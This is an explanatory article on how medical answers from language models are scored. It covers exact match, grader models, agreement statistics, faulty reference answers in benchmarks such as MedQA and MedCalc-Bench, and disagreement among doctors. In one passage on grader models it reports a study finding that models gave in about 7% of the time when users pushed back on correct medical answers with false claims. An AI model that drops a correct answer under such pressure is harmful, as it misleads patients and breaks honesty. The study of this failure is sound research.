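# Why matching a reference answer is not enough to judge medical responses from language models

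## What does it mean to score a medical answer as correct?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions for patients, students and doctors. To find out how good the answers are, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, each stored with an answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Researchers call this stored answer the reference answer, ground truth, gold answer or answer key. A person or a program compares the model's answers with the reference answers, and the share that match is the model's correctness score, or accuracy.

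A patient needs something slightly different, which is a clinically appropriate answer. An answer is clinically appropriate if its expected benefit to this patient, in this setting, outweighs its expected harm. Matching the reference answer is a proxy for clinical appropriateness. The quality of that proxy depends partly on what counts as a match, and the criteria have become looser as testing has moved from exam questions to free text.

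### Exam questions with lettered options

The best-known medical benchmark is MedQA, a public set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives a typical question on its *MedQA* results page. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease marked by a mutation in a chloride transporter. The disease is cystic fibrosis, though the question doesn't name it. The model must choose the likely effect of a resulting vitamin deficiency from four options. The correct answer is a prolonged PT, meaning that blood takes too long to clot, because people with cystic fibrosis absorb vitamin K poorly.

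To score a multiple-choice question, a program checks whether the letter in the model's reply matches the stored letter. This is called exact match. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* records the results as a grid of ones and zeros for 13 models on 1,000 questions. A model's correctness score is the number of ones divided by the number of questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) divided by all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set and counted a refusal or a cut-off reply as wrong.

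Even a rule this simple can produce misleading scores. Vals AI lists one older model, Cohere's Command R+, at 2.65%, while blind guessing among four options would score about 25%. A score that low almost certainly reflects formatting errors more than gaps in medical knowledge. Vals AI notes that the model struggled to write its answer in the required form and sometimes left out the letter.

The method spread because it costs very little. The best model in the test by Freyer and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a low reasoning setting, cost about 86 cents per thousand questions, so a run through the whole test set cost little more than a dollar. Writing reference answers to real patients' questions is far more expensive. For *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) had doctors write free-text answers to 201 questions from an online clinic. The writing and review took roughly 400 hours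 and $26,000, or about two hours and $130 a question.

Exact match is also repeatable, since the same letter earns the same mark whoever runs the test, and it needs no clinician once the questions are written. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, defends exam questions on these grounds as a quick, cheap screen. In Jin's view, a model that falls short of MedQA's pass mark of about 60% should never reach a clinical evaluation. The computer scientist Deborah Raji is more critical of this convenience. Exams are "just the most available medical tests out there", Raji said in an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, and researchers use them because the data are easy to download and run.

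MedQA now screens out almost no models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares current scores with earlier results of 50.3% for the best specially trained model of 2022, 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023, and 87% for human experts. OpenAI's o1 then reached 96.0%, a record when Stanford HAI's *Science and Medicine* reported it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% in October 2026, less than a point higher. It beat the runner-up, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by one question, and some of the reference answers are wrong, so the order at the top means very little. Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models.

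Models have not matched experts on every exam. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the best of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for experts. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that models have passed most existing benchmarks of clinical reasoning.

Whether a test measures the quality its users say it measures is a separate question from whether a model scores 97% on it. Psychologists call this construct validity. A licensing exam may be a valid test of medical knowledge but a poor test of how well a model advises a frightened parent. Raji objects on these grounds that the exams do not represent the work people want the models to do. Nananukul and Kejriwal raise a narrower doubt, that a model gets the same mark whether it reaches the right letter by working through the case, recognizing the answer among the options,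 or remembering a question from its training.

### Free text and the grader model

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same exam questions with and without the four answer choices, which real patients don't provide. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. The researchers interpret the drop mainly as a sign of how much the choices had helped, but some of it may be due to their marking, which accepted only the exam's answer. A question like "which of the following is the best next step?" can have one best answer among four choices but several good ones in a clinic.

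Free text also needs a different matching rule, because exact match would treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different answers. An older approach is to measure word overlap. BLEU, from machine translation, is roughly the share of the answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarization, is roughly the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the answer. Jin notes that these measures often fail to track human judgement. For example, "do not give warfarin" contains every word of "give warfarin" but means the opposite.

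Nananukul and Kejriwal compared overlap, the share of the reference's words that appear in an answer, with the verdicts of a language model that had read each answer. Overlap averaged 71% for answers the model accepted and 21% for answers it rejected, but the two groups' scores overlapped. If one accepted and one rejected answer are drawn at random, the accepted one has the higher overlap about 83.5% of the time. In the remaining pairs, roughly one in six, the two tie or the rejected answer scores higher. The references were short, only three or four words long.

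The language model that read the replies in that comparison was a grader model. Using one to mark free text, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, is now the usual method. The grader receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and written instructions, and returns a verdict. This costs little, though more than exact match. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) used a grader to mark 1.2 million trials, far more than any panel of doctors could read. It found that models gave in about 7% of the time when a user objected to a correct medical answer with a false claim, a failure that scoring only first answers cannot detect.

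### One matching instruction, read closely

When a language model grades open-ended answers, its marks depend on the instructions it is given. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion affect models' answers, includes its grading instructions in full. For part of the study, Testoni and Calixto turned MedQA questions into open-ended ones and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark the replies as correct or incorrect.

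The grader was to accept synonyms, extra treatments in an otherwise correct answer, and differences in specificity. For example, "third-generation cephalosporin" matches a reference answer of "ceftriaxone", an antibiotic in that class. A reply that named the reference concept "alongside other acceptable possibilities" was to count as correct if it did not contradict that concept, but a reply that excluded the reference answer was to count as incorrect.

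These rules are reasonable for checking whether a reply contains the answer the exam's writers had in mind, but they are lenient about what else it contains. In one K-QA case, a doctor was asked about high blood pressure in patients with diabetes and recommended either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two classes of blood-pressure drug, but not both together. Suppose an exam question on the same subject had "ACE inhibitor" as its reference answer. A grader following the rules to the letter could pass a reply that recommended both, because it names the reference answer and the other drug is acceptable by itself.

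The same rules can also reject good answers. A reply that recommended only the ARB would be sound by the K-QA doctor's standard, but it would probably fail because it leaves out the reference answer. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that comparison with the original exam answers can give too little credit to plausible alternatives. In their study, GPT-5.1 scored 89.21% with answer options and 69.25% without them. We can't tell from those two figures how much of the gap comes from worse answers and how much from good answers that differed from the reference.

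Researchers usually defend a grader by checking it against a person. In this case an intensive care doctor marked 82 of the replies under the same written guidelines and agreed with the grader on 89% of them. Raw agreement of this kind flatters the raters, since two people marking at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for that:

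κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Testoni and Calixto report 0.78, which implies chance agreement of about one half: (0.89 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.78. The correction matters most when nearly all the marks are the same. If two raters each passed 95% of answers at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them, and an observed agreement of 89% would then be slightly worse than chance. (Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and copes with several raters and missing marks.)

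A kappa of 0.78 is good, and Ping and colleagues got 0.866 for their grader. But the doctor in Testoni and Calixto's check was applying the same matching rule as the grader. High agreement therefore shows that the grader follows the rule much as a doctor would, but it isn't evidence that the rule picks out answers a patient should act on. Nananukul and Kejriwal's check has the same limit. Their expert, a veterinarian, endorsed 49 of 50 verdicts, but had first seen the answer key and the grader's reasons, which makes agreement easier.

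### Good answers marked wrong, poor answers marked right

Correctness scores are unreliable because some good answers are marked wrong, as with the ARB alone, which differs from the reference but would still serve the patient. Poor answers are also marked right, since a reply can contain the reference answer and still omit a warning, add bad advice or rest on reasoning that will fail for another patient.

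A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let *a* be the correctness score, *f* the share of matching answers that mislead, and *g* the share of non-matching answers that are acceptable all the same. If "mislead" covers every way in which a matching answer can fall short of being clinically appropriate, then

share appropriate = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

The first term counts the good answers that match the reference, and the second counts the good answers that don't. The following table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to two models with the same score.

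| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness score, *a* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Matching answers that mislead, *f* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Non-matching answers that are acceptable, *g* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Matching and appropriate, per 100 answers | 72 | 56 |
| Non-matching and appropriate, per 100 answers | 12 | 2 |
| Share appropriate | 84% | 58% |

A leaderboard would show these models as tied, even though Model B gives more than two and a half times as many inappropriate answers as Model A.

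Matching and non-matching answers carry equal weight only at a score of 0.50, which was about the average once Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options. At 0.97, near the top of MedQA, only 3% of answers don't match, so good answers marked wrong can add at most three points, while a rise in *f* from 0.1 to 0.3 would subtract nineteen. As scores rise, unnoticed faults in the matching answers become nearly the whole problem.

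The formula also partly supports the use of correctness scores. If *f* and *g* stay fixed, each extra point of score raises the share of appropriate answers by 1 − *f* − *g* points, which is 0.3 of a point for Model A and 0.6 for Model B. So a higher score means more appropriate answers whenever *f* and *g* add up to less than one, and a model that climbs from 50% to 90% has very likely improved. In a lettered exam, *g* should be close to zero anyway, except where the answer key is wrong, because the exam's writers choose the other three options to be worse. But *f* can't be estimated from the letters a model picks, because any explanation it would have given a patient goes unmarked.

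To estimate *f*, someone has to check the content of the matching answers, commonly with a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, usually written by doctors, that are each marked met or not met. K-QA was an early version, and OpenAI's HealthBench is a later and better-known one. In K-QA, Manes and colleagues had doctors break the 201 reference answers into 1,589 short statements and label 892 of them "Must Have", meaning that the patient has to be told. A grader model then counted how many of the Must Have statements each reply conveyed, and how many statements, Must Have or not, it contradicted. The best model they tested in 2024 conveyed 67.7% of the Must Have statements, and a single verdict of correct or incorrect would not have shown what was missing.

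K-QA's rubric scores a reply against a list of statements, all drawn from one doctor's answer with a second doctor's review, so the scores can be no better than that answer. The rubric does not penalize harmful advice that contradicts none of the statements, or give credit for a good alternative that the doctor did not think of.

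## How often are the reference answers themselves wrong?

Audits of medical benchmarks have found faults in anywhere from under 5% to more than half of the reference answers, depending on where the answers came from and how the auditors checked them. The answers come from exam boards, patients' charts, panels of specialists and, increasingly, software, including language models.

### Exam questions

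Many of the faults in exam-based benchmarks come from copying the questions into a dataset rather than from the exam writers, who know their subject. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had a practicing physician review samples from four common question sets. Some of the MedQA questions were impossible to answer as written. One asks about a photograph of a woman's nails and another about an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), but the dataset contains only text. A MedMCQA question about the blade angle for a dental cleaning has options labeled A, B, C and D, but all four are blank. Another asks for the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drug, and lists four numbers with no units.

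The answer key may still be correct for a reader who has the photograph. A model without the photograph can match the key only by guessing, using hints in the text, or having memorized the question in training. Warner and colleagues give examples of these faults but don't report how common they are.

Other answer keys are wrong. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one whose key gave the glossopharyngeal nerve as the nerve for chewing. The correct answer is the trigeminal nerve.

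A reference answer is also suspect when models agree with each other but not with it. All twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested missed the same 107 questions. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, while the reference answer was to check the pulse. In another, the option marked as correct was garbled. The researchers describe these questions as needing review because no clinician had judged them. That caution is sensible, since models trained on largely the same text can make the same mistake.

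Two projects had people recheck MedQA. In one, reported in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's paper on its Med-Gemini models, raters answered the questions, noted any missing information, and then saw the official answer. The researchers counted a label error only if a rater's final answer still did not include the official one. This probably undercounts errors, because some raters will defer to an official answer they would not have chosen themselves.

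*FindTheFlaws* (2025) focused on questions whose reference answers were more likely to be wrong. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 had matched the answer key on only 20% of the paper's 319 MedQA questions. Clinicians then read the model's answers and arguments. One group agreed with the model about 54% of the time, so on at least a third of the questions a clinician sided with GPT-4 against the answer key.

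That share can't be applied to the rest of MedQA, because selecting questions a model appeared to get wrong also selects for wrong answer keys. The clinicians may also have been persuaded by a fluent argument. Partway through, the researchers warned them that the model had scored only 20% on these questions, but their rate of agreement hardly changed, from 53.7% to 54.1%.

A reference answer can also be right when written and wrong a few years later. MedMCQA includes exam questions from as far back as 1991. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), experts compared the answers in MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on US cancer guidelines, with the latest versions of those guidelines. For the most common type of liver cancer, where the guideline changes one to three times a year, 92.2% of the questions still agreed with current guidance. For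 non-small-cell lung cancer, where it changes four to six times a year, only 43.8% did.

The researchers had also trained several models on updated guidance, and all of them scored below the original model on the lung cancer questions. More than half the reference answers to those questions were out of date, so the lower scores could easily reflect better knowledge.

### Charts and specialist panels

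Benchmarks built from patients' records are less artificial than exams in some ways, but their reference answers depend on what the record contains and how someone extracted it. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (2020) examined emrQA, a large set of questions and answers generated from medical records. The researchers sampled 100 questions that a model had answered incorrectly under exact match and found that about 90% of the apparent errors came from the dataset. Some questions were ambiguous, some reference answers were wrong, and some correct answers were missing from the key. In other cases the model had selected the right information but a slightly different stretch of text, which is a fault in the matching rule. Since the sample contained only failures, the 90% is not an error rate for emrQA as a whole.

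Records can also yield good reference answers. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tests decisions about obstetric and gynecological patients, and three resident physicians independently checked 100 randomly chosen questions against the patients' histories. At least two residents agreed on 99 of the questions, and all three gave the same verdict on 90. The researchers estimate that fewer than 5% of the benchmark's reference answers are clearly wrong. But the residents could see the reference answer as they judged it, which makes agreement easier.

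A more basic problem is that the diagnosis in the chart may be wrong. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, studied patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. A jury of three language models then scored the diagnoses made by the ward and by ten models against the panels' diagnoses, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ward averaged 2.72 for diagnostic accuracy, while the models averaged between 2.91 and 3.36. The researchers chose more than half of the cases because the ward and the models disagreed, which probably widened the gap. Still, a benchmark that used the ward's diagnoses as reference answers would have marked models down on some cases where they were closer to the specialists than the ward was.

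The specialists could be wrong too. Bassett and colleagues gave the two most senior panels the 20 cases on which the models as a group differed most from the original panels. The senior doctors saw the diagnoses from both the models and the original panels, then made their own. When scored against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models did better than the original panels. The models averaged 2.93 and the panels 2.57, though the probability that a model was ahead exceeded 95% only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

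The senior doctors agreed more with the models than with the panels, but not fully with either. Even GPT-5.1, the best model, averaged only 3.29 out of 5. The result is also weak evidence about the other 280 cases, since these 20 were the ones where a panel error was most likely. Still, the panels were probably wrong about some of the models' recorded failures, including some of the answers marked as dangerous.

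### Answers written by software

Specialist panels are expensive. Bassett and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $40 a case, and a benchmark may need thousands of reference answers, so many benchmark makers use software to write them.

MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation, shows how reference answers can go wrong. Each question describes a patient's case and asks for a clinical score, such as bleeding risk. To produce the reference answers, GPT-3.5 matched cases to suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and hand-written scripts calculated the scores. The benchmark's makers then reviewed the 1,047 test questions by hand.

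Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked those answers in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, examined each reference answer and the working behind it. It did this five times per question, and at least four of the five runs found a serious error in 26.6% of the answers.
2. The same model worked out each answer afresh without seeing the original, again five times. The runs agreed well enough to give a new answer to 887 questions. In 220 of these the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model concluded that the question couldn't be answered from the case. Together these make up 27.3% of the whole test.
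3. Three physicians took 50 of the most disputed questions, one physician to each question, and in most cases worked out the answer without seeing either version. The original answers agreed with the physicians 20% of the time and the new ones 74%.

The errors were often crude. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a hemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded a physically impossible level. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice. In another question, a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar was applied to a patient with low blood sugar.

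The first two stages are weaker evidence than their close agreement suggests, because both used the same model and could share its misreadings. The physicians' check is the best evidence, and it implies a somewhat lower error rate. If a fifth of the 286 disputed original answers were right, about 22% of the test's answers would be wrong instead of 27%. But the rate could be higher, because 160 questions never received a new answer, and Ye and colleagues expect those to be among the least reliable. They also cite a separate clinician review that recommended removing 10.3% of the test questions.

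Stinard (2026) reports the highest error rate, in *ClinicalBench*, a set of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Software generated the reference answers, and physicians corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, then audited 120 questions and judged 56% of the reference answers defective. Two outside physicians reviewed 100 items and put the share at 61% to 64%. Stinard attributes the problem mainly to how the software interpreted "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure). It treated the condition as one that had gone away, whereas doctors use the phrase for a chronic one. In eight other questions, it attributed a family member's disease to the patient.

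### What wrong answers do to a score

If 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that gives the clinically right answer every time scores 90%. It ranks below a model that has learned the answer key, which scores 100% despite getting one question in ten wrong.

If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a model's true share of right answers can be as much as *e* above its score, if it answered all the affected questions correctly and was marked wrong, or as much as *e* below, if it matched all the wrong reference answers. Two models could therefore be ranked in the wrong order whenever their scores differ by less than 2*e*. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, that means any difference of less than ten percentage points.

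This is the extreme case. If every model misses the same faulty question, as happened with the 107 that Nananukul and Kejriwal found, they all lose the same mark and their order doesn't change. So a large lead is fairly safe, but a single wrong reference answer could account for a one-question lead, like the one at the top of MedQA.

A very high score on a test with wrong reference answers is also suspicious. The MedQA leader, GPT-6.1 Sol, missed only 40 of the 1,273 questions. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, a figure assumed here for illustration, there would be about 64 wrong ones, and the model must have matched at least 24 of them. Each of those matches would be an incorrect answer, which the model could have given by remembering the question or by making the same mistake as the examiners.

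In the audits of machine-written reference answers, the errors mostly made models look worse than they were. Ye and colleagues graded the same outputs from four leading models of February 2026 against both versions of MedCalc-Bench. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. The increase varied by up to seven points between models, about as much as the gap between the best and worst original scores. In ClinicalBench, the model was right 59% of the time when the reference answer was wrong and 46% of the time when the reference answer was right, so Stinard concludes that the bad references probably lowered the model's score.

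Wrong reference answers do more lasting damage when developers train models on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one to match the original MedCalc-Bench answers and the other to match the new ones. Both copies began at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had worked out. After training, the copy that learned from the original answers averaged 38.4% and the copy that learned from the new ones averaged 51.9%. Those 50 questions were chosen because the two sets of answers disagreed, so the gap is unusually large. On the 887 questions with new answers, the gap was about nine points, but that comparison also favors the second copy because it had trained on answers produced in the same way. On MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the second copy's advantage was only about one point.

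### Repairing the answers

Defenders of correctness scores can reply that benchmarks with wrong reference answers should be fixed, and that fixing them is practical. Ye and colleagues needed physicians for only 50 of the 1,047 test questions because software had found the likely errors first. They also propose keeping the unanswerable questions and changing their reference answers to "not available", so a model gets credit for declining to give a number. The makers of MedCalc-Bench have been releasing corrected versions since November 2025.

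However, old versions remain in use. When Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it reported results on MedCalc-Bench. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce those results and found that they fit the original version much better than a corrected one. Stinard left the faulty ClinicalBench answers in the public test and reserved the corrections for a later version, without rescoring the models.

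Warner and colleagues note that newer grader models can sometimes also correct a poor reference answer as they mark, without anyone having planned it. This may be fairer to the model under test, but the score then no longer measures agreement with the published answers, and two graders may give different marks to the same reply.

Correcting every reference answer would not prevent a model from memorizing the answers, or show when a matching reply omits a warning. The physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues also found questions that could not be fixed by correcting the answer, because more than one answer was defensible. Many cases ran over weeks or months, and the question didn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point of the illness, or at discharge.

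In other cases the answer depended on which guideline the doctor followed. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose to an equivalent amount of morphine. Under older US federal guidance, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. Under the current guidance they multiply by 4.7, with a warning that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A dose of 80 mg a day therefore converts to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the old rule, so a doctor there could defend either number, but MedCalc-Bench can store only one as the reference answer.

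## How far do doctors agree on the right answer?

Anyone with an anatomy textbook could correct the exam question about the nerve for chewing, but the methadone question is ambiguous, and no correction would settle it. In such cases, qualified doctors with the same information choose different defensible answers, and they may still disagree after checking their work.

A single reference answer can't show whether doctors agree on the question. To find out, several doctors have to judge the same material independently.

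### Split marks on HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based benchmark, has an unusually large set of doctors' judgments. Doctors read a conversation and a model's reply, then marked whether the reply met a criterion, for example one about sending the user to emergency care or asking for missing details. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 marks from 186 doctors on 29,511 cases, where a case is one conversation, one reply and one criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

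Chance could explain much of the doctors' agreement on the other 77.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. If we treat every case as having two graders, which is nearly true, kappa is about 0.36. The doctor and grader model in Testoni and Calixto's study reached a kappa of 0.78, but their task was easier because they were checking replies against an exam answer.

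Two doctors could recommend the same treatment and still disagree about whether a reply explained it well enough, so the 22.5% is also not the share of medical questions that lack an agreed answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at what the marks depended on by dividing the variance, a measure of how much the marks differ from one another, into three shares.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | What it means |
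|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 2.4% | Few doctors were much stricter or more lenient than the rest |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Replies met some criteria more often than others |
| The remainder | 81.8% | Everything else, including the quality of the reply, a doctor's reaction to that particular case, and chance |

The small share attributed to the doctor means that a few harsh markers do not cause most of the splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying doctors, the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Specialty also made little difference. Doctors split on 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 20.8% of family medicine cases, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably.

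The 81.8% overstates disagreement between doctors, because this remaining variation in the marks also includes differences between good and bad replies that both doctors saw. For met-or-not-met marks, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two doctors differ, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, and about 20 of the 81.8 points must come from differences between replies that the doctors agreed about.

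When the researchers modeled the doctors' disagreement directly, the criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Doctors split slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones. Rewriting the most contentious criteria would probably prevent few of the splits.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Uncertainty is reducible if more information or clearer wording would remove it, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer. Doctors had already tagged some of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty, separately from the marking, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare how often the markers disagreed on each type.

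| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Doctors split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a split in two groups. The odds were 28 to 72, or 0.39, with reducible uncertainty and 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15, with no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so it may have a modest effect, but not one close to that of missing information.

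Doctors could disagree about a response because the question leaves out information. For example, a parent might ask how much fever medicine to give a child but not mention the child's weight. One doctor may want the reply to ask for the weight first, while another may be satisfied with a table of doses. They would not have this disagreement if the parent had given the weight.

The result for irreducible uncertainty is more surprising. The doctors were marking replies against criteria, so they could agree on a mark while disagreeing about treatment where the evidence was unsettled. For example, a surgeon who would operate and a colleague who would wait can both see that a reply described the two options fairly.

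The comparison also doesn't adjust for which criterion the doctors were marking. Across all of HealthBench, they split on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of cases about hedging (expressing a suitable degree of uncertainty). Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the criterion and not from the missing information.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the effect as small, since the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether doctors split, but it could matter more in practice. Across the three groups, doctors split on about 19% of cases. If filling the gaps brought the rate for reducible cases down to that of the others, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, nearly a third fewer splits. This assumes that the gaps cause the disagreement. But real patients leave things out, and a benchmark that supplies every detail can't test whether a model requests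 missing information.

### How firm is the ceiling?

When doctors disagree, no model can agree with all of them, so their disagreement limits how well any model can score. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that this limit is largely "structural", or built into the task, but their data can't establish that.

The main difficulty is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Nearly every split was one against one, which could mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one doctor misread the reply. Two very different situations would each produce a split rate of 22.5%:

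- On every case, 87% of doctors would give the same mark and 13% would dissent.
- On 45% of cases doctors are divided exactly in half, and on the other 55% they are unanimous.

In the first situation, nearly every case has a clear majority view, and a larger panel would usually find it. In the second, almost half the cases have no majority view. We can't tell which situation is closer to the truth from only two marks per case.

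Some of the disagreement must be noise within one person, such as a lapse of attention or a change of mind, but no doctor marked the same case twice, so nobody can say how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite evidence that pathologists who reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. It would limit how well any one doctor's marks can be predicted, but averaging over more doctors would reduce it.

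The researchers also tried to predict when doctors would disagree, using the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and a numerical summary of the text's meaning, but had little success. Features they didn't test might predict disagreement better.

Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the questions and the instructions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomized trial in which 92 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. Three graders agreed on the scoring of 328 of 400 completed cases. Their pooled kappa was 0.80, but kappa for individual cases ranged from 0.58 to 0.90.

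Even within medical ethics, how often physicians agree varies between studies. Physicians in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* agreed with each other 55.9% of the time. A panel of physicians in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* reached a kappa of 0.77 on 44 cases about patient autonomy, which means their raw agreement was at least 77%.

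However, detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), 15 Australian-trained clinicians rated 250 outputs, mostly from AI models, on ten qualities such as accuracy, safety and completeness. They rated each quality on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or marked it as not applicable. The rubric came with definitions and scoring guidance, which a panel of 23 experts had revised over three rounds.

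Pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four ratings into agree and disagree, the range rose to 59.3% to 79.6%. They conclude that much of the variation was in the strength of a judgment rather than its direction. This is partly fair, but merging categories would raise agreement even if the ratings were random. Pairs also still disagreed on about a fifth to two fifths of the ratings, either about whether the output was good enough or about whether the quality applied at all.

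The rubric asked each of the 15 clinicians to imagine an expert's reply before rating the output, so each was in effect comparing it with their own reference answer. Only three said they were very confident in forming one, and eight were only somewhat confident, so it is not surprising that their ratings differed.

### The score a doctor could expect

Disagreement limits the scores of good doctors as well as good models. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out the score to expect by treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose the reference answer is the majority view, and a share *p* of doctors hold it. Another doctor from the same pool then has a probability *p* of giving that answer, so on a set of such questions

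expected accuracy = *p*

If doctors agree more on some questions than on others, the expected accuracy is the average of *p* across all the questions. On 100 questions where doctors split 60/40, a new doctor should score about 60% and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. If doctors split 90/10 instead, the new doctor is almost certain to reach 80%.

Many reference answers come from one doctor rather than a majority, which lowers the scores further. If every question has two possible answers, doctors split 60/40 on each, and the benchmark stores the answer of one randomly chosen doctor, a second doctor will match it 52% of the time. Both doctors hold the majority view with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both hold the minority view with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The best strategy, always giving the majority view, matches the stored answer 60% of the time.

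| Who answers | Score if one doctor sets the key | Score if the majority sets the key |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always gives the majority view | 60% | 100% |
| A second doctor | 52% | 60% |
| A coin | 50% | 50% |

If one doctor's view were the answer key, it would take a few thousand questions to distinguish a qualified doctor from someone answering by coin flip. A model that scored 58% on such a test would look poor, but 58% would be close to the best possible score.

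The majority column shows that disagreement among doctors doesn't always limit a model's score. Elangovan and colleagues write that any classifier's expected accuracy is about 60% when doctors split 60/40, but this holds only if the classifier answers as another doctor would. A model that had learned to predict how a panel votes could score well above the panel's own doctors. Such a score would show that it predicts doctors' opinions well, but not necessarily that it is better at medicine.

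Elangovan and colleagues tested their formula on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had set the reference answers by majority, and three others had read the same images. For an enlarged heart, the five radiologists divided three to two on 142 images and four to one on 196, and were unanimous on 162. The researchers used 97% as the value of *p* for unanimous images, to allow for the occasional dissenter. The expected accuracy is therefore

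(142 × 0.60 + 196 × 0.80 + 162 × 0.97) / 500 ≈ 0.80

The three other radiologists averaged 81%. The formula was less exact for support devices (medical hardware visible on the X-ray), but those images show most clearly how disagreement can make a weak model hard to detect.

| How the five radiologists divided | Images | Expected accuracy | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
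| Three to two | 50 | 60% | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Four to one | 105 | 80% | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 97% | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| All images | 500 | 90% | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The radiologists led the models by five to seven points on images that split the panel three to two, by 13 or 14 points on images that split it four to one, and by 26 points on unanimous images. A benchmark of only the three-to-two images would have made the models look nearly as good as radiologists, even though they missed devices, or reported ones that weren't there, on images where all five radiologists agreed.

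For this reason Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, particularly when experts themselves score below about 80%. They also want benchmark makers to publish how many opinions they collected for each question.

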